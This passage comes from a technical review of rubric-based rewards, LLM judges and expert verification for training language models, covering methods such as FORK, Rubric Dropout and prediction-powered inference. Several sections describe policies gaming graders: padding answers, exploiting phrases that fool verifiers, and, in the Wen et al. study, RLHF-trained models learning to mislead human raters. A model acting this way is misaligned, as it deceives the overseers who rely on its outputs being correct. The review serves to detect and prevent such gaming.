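ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28 lost points without losing coverage. Halving the length limit recovered only about 1 point, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. But having the grader give one overall score, as Gunjal and colleagues had done, worked just as well in medicine and required no new rubrics. In science, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

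All of these policies still scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. Training the model to imitate example answers that came with the rubrics, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3 but lowered MedQA accuracy to 59.5%.

### Adding precision to coverage

Grouping makes it costlier to miss a criterion, but a false sentence that breaks no criterion or failure clause still costs nothing. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, introduce a reward called FORK that can penalise it. They treat rubric coverage as recall, $R$, and add a precision term, $P$, which is the share of the answer's sentences that are both factually correct and necessary. The reward combines them as

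$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where a higher $\beta$ gives more weight to coverage. To decide which sentences are necessary, the grader matches them to criteria. Each criterion has one credit, which the sentences that address it share equally, so repeating a point earns nothing extra. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for that answer.

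For example, suppose someone asks whether to take antibiotics for a cold, and the rubric has three criteria:

- The answer states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections (7 points).
- It explains when to see a doctor (5 points).
- It recommends rest and fluids (3 points).

The policy writes four correct, necessary sentences that meet the first two criteria, so its coverage is 12/15, or 0.8. A second version adds that adults can safely take 10 grams of paracetamol a day, which is false and dangerous because the usual maximum is 4 grams.

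| Answer | Coverage | Precision | FORK reward ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct sentences | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus the false dose | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If GRPO compared only these two answers, the coverage reward would give both an advantage of zero, so the policy would learn nothing from the error. With FORK, the correct answer gets +1 and the dangerous one gets −1.

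The penalty doesn't depend on how serious the error is. A true but unnecessary remark about the history of penicillin would also lower the reward to 0.80. In an answer with 40 good sentences and the same coverage, adding the false dose would lower the reward by only 0.01.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, and GPT-5.4 graded the results. For the win rate, GPT-5.4 compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's without seeing the rubric.

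| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length compared with untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 1.0 |
| Coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Coverage, plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| FORK ($\beta = 1$) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 1.5 |

FORK kept most of the gain in coverage and avoided most of the padding. Raising $\beta$ to 1.25 increased coverage to 35.8, with a precision of 49.0. The two general criteria in the third row required the whole answer to be factually correct and free of unnecessary content. They hardly helped, so checking sentence by sentence seems important.

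The evidence on factual accuracy is weaker. GPT-5.4 rated factual correctness separately, and FORK's policy scored better than the coverage policies but about the same as the untrained model. FORK therefore seems to prevent the usual decline in accuracy rather than improve accuracy. Its grader judges each sentence without searching, and the grader's verdicts on correctness had a correlation of 0.70 with the majority verdict of three stronger models. If the grader wrongly judged 10 grams of paracetamol to be safe, the policy would receive no penalty for saying so, as long as the grader also judged the sentence necessary.

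### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues keep the rubric unchanged but hide a random part of it at each training step. All answers to the same question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. This is meant to stop a trick for satisfying one criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, from earning a reward every time.

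Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was used to track its progress. On medical questions, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% and averaged 28.2% late in training, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Hiding about half of the criteria raised the stronger grader's late average from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Across three model sizes, the largest gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science.

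Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were about equally high, so developers who could recognise the peak and stop there would gain little from dropout. But recognising it requires regular checks with a better grader, which cost 20 times as much here.

Hiding criteria at random has less effect when some of them are similar. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. A second version, Block Dropout, hides similar criteria as a group, which raises that figure to 50%. It further improved the stronger grader's scores in both subjects and at every model size.

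Neither version can make up for a missing criterion. In the paracetamol example, the rubric doesn't mention the dose, so the false sentence does not lower the score, whichever criteria remain.

### Looking for gaps before training

In *Rubric Armor* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues try to find criteria that are missing from a rubric. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in the current rubric. If a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric checks only whether the answer names the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full reward. The revised rubric also checks where the answer places Paris.

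The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The revised rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, and the best rival method 74.0%. The number of criteria barely changed, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists. When the model only described possible defects instead of writing bad answers, accuracy fell to 71.7%.

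Policies trained with the revised rubrics led in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the comparisons used general benchmarks that don't measure factual accuracy separately. The method also catches only errors that the attacking model generates and the judge detects. The revised rubric for France would catch an answer that puts Paris in Asia, but probably not one that gets the city's population wrong.

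## How do model verifiers compare with human expert raters?

A physician who reads an answer can catch a wrong dose that a rubric doesn't mention, so researchers usually test model verifiers by comparing their verdicts with those of experts. The results are hard to interpret because, on some medical tasks, experts agree with each other no more often than they agree with a model, and audits have found many mistakes in answer keys that experts wrote.

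### Crowd workers, experts and panels

Human raters can be crowd workers, single experts or adjudicated panels. Crowd workers are members of the public paid to grade outputs, often within a few minutes and without special knowledge of the subject. A single expert, such as a physician or lawyer, knows the subject but can still misread an answer or hold a minority view. An adjudicated panel collects separate verdicts from several experts, then settles disagreements by vote, discussion or a senior colleague's decision.

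If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. The gain is smaller if all three learned the same outdated guideline, and the panel costs at least three times as much as one expert. Panels may also drop the hardest cases, as *ProcessBench* did, so a verifier's score against such a panel gives little information about those cases.

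### Agreement, kappa and accuracy

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high by chance if both raters accept nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater accepted the same share of items as before but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

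For example, suppose an expert and a model each check the same 100 claims.

| | Model accepts | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 89 | 5 |
| Expert rejects | 5 | 1 |

The model and the expert agree on 90 of the 100 claims. But each accepts 94% of the claims, so chance alone would produce 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 88.7%, agreement. Kappa is therefore 0.013 / 0.113, or about 0.11. It is low because the model rejected only one of the six claims that the expert rejected.

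If the expert is right about all 100 claims, the model's true positive rate is 94.7% and its false positive rate is 83.3%, so J, the difference between them, is also 0.11. Kappa and J are always equal when the expert is right and both raters accept the same share of items. Kappa is thus a better guide than raw agreement to whether a verifier would make a useful reward. In practice, kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, cites a judge that agreed with people on 80% of items but had a kappa of 0.59.

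Neither measure shows how accurate the model is, because the expert can be wrong too. If an expert is right with probability $a$ and a model with probability $b$, and their mistakes on yes-or-no questions are independent, they agree with probability

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

If an expert is right 90% of the time, a model that is right 95% of the time will agree with the expert on 86% of verdicts, and a perfect model will agree on 90%. A model that reproduced all the expert's verdicts, including the mistakes, would agree on 100%. Agreement well above 90% would therefore indicate shared mistakes rather than greater accuracy.

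Shared mistakes are a particular concern when all the raters are models. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies and found that 13 involved no human experts. Among the others, the median number of experts was three. The review argues that a judge and the model it grades can have the same gaps in knowledge, in which case their agreement doesn't show that the grading is accurate.

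### How well do non-experts spot false statements?

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers et al., 2025), a study from Apple and the University of Cambridge, compared people and models on the same pairs of long factual answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each prompt, and the researchers inserted factual errors into one of them. Three non-expert annotators chose the better answer or declared a tie.

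The annotators declared a tie in 18% of cases. In the rest, they picked the answer without the planted errors 76.83% of the time. The simplest GPT-4o judge had to choose every time, so a fairer comparison would count the annotators' ties as random guesses, which would make them right about 72% of the time overall.

| GPT-4o judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
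| Detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |

The SAFE-based search tool raised the simple judge from well below the human figure to slightly above it, but a more detailed prompt achieved most of this gain without search. That prompt had the model write its own answer before comparing the two, similar to the remedy that lowered the false positive rate in Zhou's mathematics experiment. This probably works here because the LongFact prompts cover well-documented topics. Search should matter more for obscure facts, where the model's own answer would often be wrong.

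The human figure may also be slightly too low. GPT-4o-mini could have made its own mistakes in the unedited answers, so some choices counted as wrong may have been defensible.

People's judgement of facts also depends on how an answer is worded. In a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, cited by Findeis and colleagues, raters noticed fewer factual errors when an answer sounded assertive. If such ratings supply the reward, a policy can get a higher reward by removing "probably" from a doubtful claim than by checking the claim.

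RLHF can teach a policy to exploit such weaknesses without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with standard RLHF, then gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing these raters but no better at the tasks. The raters' false positive rate rose by 24.1% on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, and by 18.3% on APPS, a set of programming problems.

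This is the human counterpart of the inflation seen with LLM judges. The time limit probably contributed, since a rater who ran the code or reread the text would be harder to persuade. But people paid to grade thousands of answers rarely have much longer.

### How often do physicians disagree?

Experts rely less on style because they can recognise a false claim, but they still often disagree. HealthBench includes a set of answers that more than one physician graded. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, in which 186 physicians marked whether an answer met a criterion. Most cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

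The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. If every case had exactly two graders, kappa would be about 0.36. Disagreement on this scale is common in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies were 75.3% concordant overall and 48% concordant for borderline abnormalities.

The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, the criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. That last share includes real differences between answers, since some meet a criterion and others don't, as well as graders' random errors, so it isn't a measure of disagreement.

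The 2.4% figure is more informative because it means that few physicians are consistently strict or lenient. Replacing the most unusual graders would therefore barely reduce disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

Questions with more context and clearer phrasing might help a little more. The odds of a split were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous phrasing, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. But these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians split most often, in 30.0% of cases, on criteria about whether an answer should have asked for more information. Unlike a claim checker, experts can notice that an answer leaves something out, but they often disagree about what it should have included.

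These disagreements limit how well any model grader can score. HealthBench reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A grader that marked everything as "met" would match 77% of the physicians' verdicts but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. According to Li, Akhtar and colleagues, physicians compared with each other scored between 0.569 and 0.730, so GPT-4.1 was near the top of the human range. Newer models may be more accurate than GPT-4.1, but comparing them with physicians who disagree this much could hardly show it.

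### Smaller judgements are more consistent

Experts agree more about facts when they judge one sentence at a time. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians graded 300 answers to patients' questions, written by GPT-4, Llama-3.1-405B or other physicians. Their agreement on correctness, measured by Randolph's kappa, was 0.74 for whole answers and between 0.88 and 0.90 for single sentences, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings. Randolph's kappa sets the chance level by the number of labels alone, so these figures aren't comparable with Cohen's kappa. Agreement on relevance was lower for single sentences, at about 0.3 compared with 0.71 for whole answers, presumably because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer.

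The same experiment suggests that presentation sways experts too. When the graders rated whole answers, physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness and GPT-4's scored 0.92. When they rated individual sentences, physicians' answers scored 0.99 and GPT-4's scored 0.98. The physicians' answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders mistook length and elaboration for correctness.

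Rating by sentence was more consistent but slower. Physicians took an average of 239 seconds to grade a whole answer and 460 seconds to rate up to six of its sentences. At the study's rate of $25 an hour, that is $1.66 and $3.19 per answer. For a training run with 256,000 answers, like those in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, one verdict on each whole answer would take about 17,000 hours and cost $425,000, while rating by sentence would take about 33,000 hours and cost $817,000. Many specialists would charge far more than $25 an hour, and a panel of three would triple the total.

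### How closely do models match experts?

Agreement between models and experts varies greatly between tasks. In 13 healthcare studies that Li, Li and colleagues compared, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. Agreement was lowest on a task with four possible labels for the relation between two biomedical concepts. It was highest for a group of four models that scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. Agreement was 0.89 for checks of individual facts in summaries of hospital stays and 0.73 for grading of mental health counselling.

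The way experts' ratings are combined into a reference can affect measured agreement as much as the choice of judge. One judge had an agreement of 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert, but only 0.51 when it had to match the majority. The higher figure partly measures how often the experts disagreed, because any verdict on a yes-or-no question that divides them matches at least one expert.

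A judge can also do well on ordinary cases but poorly on altered ones. In another study in the review, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it validated medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the researchers perturbed them. The second figure may be more relevant to training, because a policy that learns from a judge gradually moves away from ordinary cases.

Comparing experts with each other and with a model on the same items is more informative. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) did this with claims about medical evidence. The reference texts were Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many studies on a clinical question. To measure factual precision, two experts and GPT-5.4-mini labelled each claim in a model's answer as supported by the review, contradicted by it or neither. To measure recall, they labelled whether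 the answer covered each fact in the review's conclusions.

| Raters | Precision: agreement | Precision: kappa | Recall: agreement | Recall: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and expert | 69.1% | 0.519 | 83.2% | 0.658 |
| Expert and model, average | 69.5% | 0.512 | 85.4% | 0.695 |

On these measures, the model was practically interchangeable with a second expert. That would imply similar accuracy if the experts' and the model's mistakes were all independent. The experts disagreed with each other on almost a third of the precision labels, even though they had a trusted review to check the claims against. Most disagreement between an expert and the model could therefore come from the difficulty of the task rather than a weakness of the model.

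Evidence from law is scarcer and older. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' labels with those experts had agreed on, using 200 items from each dataset. With a plain prompt, four models from 2024 and early 2025 got 83.5% to 86.5% right on CUAD, a dataset of contract clauses, but only 43% to 47% on FoDS, which asks what role a passage plays in a court's decision. Current models may do much better, but the gap shows that a verifier's accuracy on one legal task is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. These tests also measured how well models label legal texts, not how well they check another model's legal answers for false statements.

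### What experts notice that model judges miss

Average agreement doesn't show which errors a judge misses. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into open-ended ones and had four models answer them. Medical experts and an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then marked the answers correct or incorrect, with the official answer for reference.

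The experts accepted 220 of 743 answers and the judge accepted 270, with a kappa of 0.649. These figures imply that they agreed on about 84% of the answers, and that the judge accepted about 83 that an expert had rejected and rejected about 33 that an expert had accepted. If the experts were right, the judge's true positive rate was 85%, its false positive rate was 16%, and J was 0.69. By the formula for fixed verdicts, training on this judge with a weak KL penalty would raise accuracy from 30% to about 69%. Almost a third of the answers would still be wrong, and the judge would accept them.

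To find out what caused such disagreements, a senior physician studied 74 answers on which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven AI judges. The physician set aside three because their official answers were inconsistent with current medical knowledge. The table shows the most distinctive patterns among the other 71. An answer can appear in more than one row.

| Feature of the answer | Answers | Accepted by the expert | Accepted by all seven judges |
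|---|---|---|---|
| An error in extra content that the question didn't ask for | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| A medical term that doesn't exist | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| A misspelt or wrongly written medical term | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| A valid reading of the question that differs from the official one | 20 | 19 | 1 |

The judges seem to have looked mainly for the official answer. If a response contained it, they tended to overlook errors elsewhere, much as graders with rubrics miss injected errors that no criterion covers. If it didn't, they tended to reject the response even when it was correct. For example, some of the original questions asked which of several statements was false. Without the list of options, a model could only make up its own false statement, which was reasonable but didn't match the official answer.

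The judges' tolerance of extra errors matters more for training, because a policy could add false remarks to a correct answer without losing reward. An expert would also catch an invented term that might look plausible to a model or a crowd worker.

The physician studied only cases of disagreement, so the table doesn't show how often judges make these mistakes overall. The table also depends on the reliability of individual experts. The researchers had excluded one of the six experts from the main comparison because this expert's verdicts on control questions differed from the others'. That expert accounts for 28 of the 71 answers in the table. Without those answers, the number of valid alternative readings falls from 20 to 7, but the other patterns remain clear.

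### When the expert's answer key is wrong

RLVR often relies on expert judgement in the form of an answer key, which someone writes once and a program applies thousands of times. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions contributed by specialists in many fields, shows how unreliable such keys can be. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, taken from HLE and three other benchmarks. They determined whether the question, its key, the grader or the model was at fault.

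| Benchmark | Flawed question or key | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, physics questions | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The model was actually wrong on only 8 of the 98 HLE questions. The 86 flawed questions make up 43% of the 202 physics questions in the test, and the physicists did not check the questions that the model had passed. The flaws include ambiguous questions and missing assumptions as well as false answers. Similarly, a question in another benchmark, CritPt, about the energy of a quantum system did not specify which of two conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

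Most of the grader's mistakes came from rules that failed to recognise equivalent formulas. On one PHYBench problem, the model gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and scored zero, even though this equals the answer key's $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

After the physicists excluded the flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the HLE physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The physicists saw the model's responses while they examined the keys, so a persuasive response may have influenced some of their verdicts, as it did for raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment. But other audits also suggest that HLE contains many wrong answers. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of HLE's answers in chemistry and biology were likely wrong. They also report that model scores rose substantially after *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and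 colleagues, 2026) revised the exam.

In training, a wrong answer key does harm when one of the policy's samples matches it, because any correct answers in the same group of samples then become less likely. If the policy never produces the answer in the key, the question is only wasted.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, took more care with their answer key but still had to correct it. They collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. They asked for numerical answers to avoid needing an LLM judge to compare formulas, which they considered an extra source of error. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers revealed two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, and the researchers changed the key to allow for this. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of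 the final answers right.

As models improve, mistakes in the answer key cause a larger share of the disagreements between model and key. Suppose a key is right 90% of the time, a model is right 98% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The key is wrong and the model right on 9.8% of questions, while the reverse is true on 1.8%. When the two disagree, the key is wrong in about five cases out of six.

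## Where does expert time improve automatic verification most?

Correcting answer keys and rubrics is probably the best first use of expert time, because a correction to a key changes every later verdict on that question, while judging a single answer settles only that answer. Experts can also help choose a verifier, audit the answers it accepts and settle cases where verifiers disagree. Of these, only repeated audits can show that a policy has learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

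### Correcting keys and rubrics

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics to Japanese healthcare. A language model drafted the changes and cited sources, a specialist accepted or edited them, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The budget was one hour of physician time per conversation, or about 11,000 yen.

Correcting one criterion could change many verdicts. In a conversation about chest pain, a criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers from 18 models met it, but 48 of them met the Japanese version of the criterion, which requires the number 119.

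The physicians also found mistakes unrelated to Japan. One HealthBench criterion deducted 8 points for sound advice on what to do as emergency services arrive. Another gave 7 points for suggesting that a breastfeeding mother with postpartum depression split or skip doses of her antidepressant. A third, in the same rubric, deducted 10 points for recommending such changes without consulting a psychiatrist. A policy trained on this rubric would earn the 7 points every time it gave the potentially dangerous advice.

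Specialists kept the model's draft for 80.7% of criteria and wrote only 4.4% from scratch. The model was good at replacing phone numbers, drugs and guidelines, but physicians had to do most of the pruning, splitting and reweighting. Having experts review drafts therefore saves expert time, although a reviewer who starts from a draft may overlook what it omits.

### Choosing a verifier

Hisada and colleagues also used physicians' labels to choose a grader. Two physicians judged whether an answer met each criterion, and a further review settled their disagreements, which gave 997 final labels. The researchers then tested nine grader settings against these labels. The table shows some of the results (balanced F1 is another name for macro-F1).

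| Grader | Balanced F1 | Cost of 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | Run locally |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | $5.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.846 | $0.84 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium reasoning | 0.825 | Run locally |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | $1.11 |
| One physician compared with the other | 0.756 | – |

The researchers set their selection rule before comparing the graders. A grader counted as equivalent to the best one if the 95% interval for the difference ruled out a gap of 0.03 or more. Among equivalent graders, they preferred one they could run themselves, then the cheapest commercial one. They chose Qwen with reasoning turned off and kept Gemini as a second grader to check Qwen.

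The two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the final labels, slightly above the best grader, but this comparison favours them because their own verdicts went into those labels. All nine settings scored higher than the physicians' agreement with each other, which doesn't make them better than a physician.

About 1,000 labels were enough to rule out the weaker graders, and more would mainly help to rank graders that are almost equally good. More labels would not solve the larger problem that the labelled answers came from ordinary models, not from a policy trained against the grader. Agreement with labels on such answers has been a poor guide to how reliable a verifier remains during training.

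Expert labels can also train the grader. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 verdicts by physicians on whether answers met rubric criteria. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.782 to 0.844 against one group of physicians and from 0.771 to 0.808 against another. The test answers came from 11 models not used in training, but they probably concerned the same 250 medical cases as the training answers, so the gain may be smaller on new cases. In *JHealthBench-L*, choosing Qwen over GPT-6.1-Sol as the grader gained 0.056 with about a fiftieth as many labels. The datasets differ, but testing existing graders first seems to be a better use of expert time.

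### Auditing the answers a verifier accepts

Suppose experts review 200 randomly chosen answers that the verifier accepted, and find 10 wrong. The estimated error rate among accepted answers is 5%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, shows how far off this estimate could be:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

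With $\hat p = 0.05$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 3% to 9%. Reviewing 800 answers and finding 40 wrong would narrow it to 3.7% to 6.7%, so halving the interval's width takes four times as many reviews. Even if the experts found no errors in 200 answers, the true error rate could be almost 2%.

Evaluating an answer in *CQA-EVAL* took about four minutes and cost $1.66. At that rate, an audit of 200 answers would take about 13 hours and cost $332, so developers could afford to repeat it many times during a training run.

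Checking accepted answers is an especially good use of expert time because training makes those answers more likely, including the wrong ones. With fixed verdicts and a weak KL penalty, accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct, so auditing the starting policy's accepted answers also gives a forecast of accuracy after training. In this example, about 5% of answers would still be wrong, provided the policy found no new way to fool the verifier.

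Training may well teach the policy to exploit a flaw in the verifier, so the audit sample has to come from the current policy. Suppose a phrase that fools the verifier appears in 1 of every 1,000 accepted answers before training. A sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including it. If training spreads the phrase to half of all answers, a new sample of 200 would contain about 100 examples, while the old audit would still show almost no problem.

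An audit of accepted answers can't reveal correct answers that the verifier rejected. Suppose the verifier accepts 700 of 1,000 answers, and 35 of the accepted answers (5%) are wrong. The table shows two possibilities for the 300 rejected answers.

| Correct answers among the 300 rejected | True positive rate | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98% | 11% | 0.87 |
| 120 | 85% | 16% | 0.68 |

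The audit gives the same 5% in both cases. It also doesn't determine the false positive rate, which depends on the total number of wrong answers. Experts therefore need to review a random sample of rejected answers too, though this sample can be smaller if false acceptances are the main concern.

### Correcting many automatic labels with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a large set of automatic verdicts with a small set of expert ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe an estimate that, for right-or-wrong verdicts, comes to

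$$\hat\theta = p + \frac{k_{\text{expert}} - k_{\text{judge}}}{m}$$

The judge alone checks $n$ answers and accepts a share $p$ of them. The judge and the experts both check another $m$ answers, of which the experts accept $k_{\text{expert}}$ and the judge accepts $k_{\text{judge}}$. The fraction corrects for the judge being more lenient or stricter than the experts.

For example, suppose a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts check a further 200, of which the judge accepted 160. They find that 20 of those 160 are wrong and 6 of the 40 rejected answers are correct. The experts accept 146 answers, 14 fewer than the judge, so the correction is −14/200, or −7 points. This lowers the estimated accuracy from 80% to 73%.

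The estimate's variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d-(\theta-p)^2}{m}$$

where $\theta$ is the true accuracy and $d$ is the share of verdicts on which the judge and experts differ. With $p = 0.80$, $\theta = 0.73$ and $d = 0.13$, the 95% interval is 73% plus or minus 5.0 points. The 200 expert labels alone would give 6.2 points, and it would take about 307 of them to match PPI. The judge's labels therefore save the experts about a third of the work.

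A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge and experts differed on 30% of answers, with the same net correction, the margin would grow to 7.6 points. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving a less informative judge less weight. In the original example, it reduces the margin to 4.7 points.

An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the judge's error rates:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

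Agnoli and colleagues used human checks to correct an automatic classifier's estimate of what share of statements in Google's AI Overviews were supported by the pages they cited. The classifier marked 47.1% as supported. Two people checked 100 statements, and compared with their verdicts, the classifier had a true positive rate of 76.1% and a false positive rate of 9.1%. The corrected figure is (47.1 − 9.1) / (76.1 − 9.1), or 56.7%.

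The interval also widened, from 46.1–48.2% to 45.3–68.6%, because the original did not account for the classifier's mistakes. If the 100 statements were a random sample, PPI would give about 60%, with an interval of 52–68%. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is at least as precise as the Rogan–Gladen estimator whenever the judge is better than chance.

They also tested these methods on 414 to 494 human comparisons between chatbots, keeping 10% of the human verdicts. For some combinations of judge and chatbots, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should, and were 27 to 30 points wide. The usual formula would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human verdicts alone, so the judges seem to have been too weak to save any human work.

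Experts judge single claims, but factual precision is scored for a whole answer. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts PPI to a similar mismatch in search, where people judge documents but the score is for a query. A simple alternative is to have experts check every claim in a random sample of answers.

### What the correction can do for a reward

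PPI estimates an average, so it doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong. In the example above, subtracting 0.07 from every reward, or lowering only the reward for accepted answers from 1 to 0.93, would have no effect on training because GRPO's normalisation cancels both changes.

Developers can still use the corrected average to compare verifiers or checkpoints, and to stop training when the judge's scores keep rising but the corrected accuracy doesn't. Each checkpoint needs new expert labels, because the method assumes that the answers experts labelled resemble the ones being corrected, and training changes the model's answers. Chen, Lu and colleagues leave the case where the two sets differ to future work.

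An audit can improve the reward if the errors share a visible feature. Suppose 30% of accepted answers that mention a dose are wrong, compared with 2% of the others. Developers could then withhold the reward from answers that mention a dose until a better verifier has checked them. They would need to audit enough answers of each kind to find such a difference.

### Sending only uncertain cases to experts

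Experts don't have to review every answer. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, reserves expert review of individual cases mainly for those whose provisional verdicts are unstable, conflicting, or dependent on context or subtle policy distinctions. How well this works depends on whether those cases include most of the errors.

*JHealthBench-L* gives some idea of the trade-off between saving expert time and finding problems. In the final review, physicians requested changes to 65 of 1,020 criteria. Criteria that specialists had left as plain translations made up 15% of the total but accounted for 21 of the 65. Reviewing only the plain translations would have saved 85% of the work but missed two thirds of the problems.

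The researchers had also asked a model to predict how much revision each rubric needed. Its prediction matched the first physician's rating on only 33 of 79 rubrics. Two physicians gave the same rating on 43 of 80, so the need for revision was hard to judge in advance. Physicians therefore reviewed every case in full.

Disagreement between verifiers is another common reason to call in an expert, but it can't reveal mistakes that the verifiers share. Suppose one verifier accepts 10,000 answers and a second rejects 1,000 of them. Experts review a random half of the disputed answers and find 200 of the 500 wrong. They also review a random 5% of the other 9,000 and find 9 of the 450 wrong.

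The estimated total weights each error by the inverse of the probability that experts reviewed the answer. The 200 errors found among disputed answers therefore represent 400, and the 9 found among answers both verifiers accepted represent 180, for a total of 580 wrong answers, or 5.8%. Dividing the 209 errors by the 950 reviews would overstate the error rate at 22%. Reviewing only the disputed answers, even all of them, would find about 400 errors and miss the other 180. Training would then continue to reinforce those 180, so some expert time should always go to answers that both verifiers accept.

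### Making expert labels consistent

Expert labels are less useful if they depend on who gave them. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work, recommend a workflow for this:

1. Draft the labelling guideline with a language model, revise it by hand, then have a model look for known faults, such as ambiguous definitions and missing edge cases.
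2. Have experts label a small batch of varied and difficult examples independently, then discuss their disagreements and update the guideline.
3. Have them label the full set, again independently.
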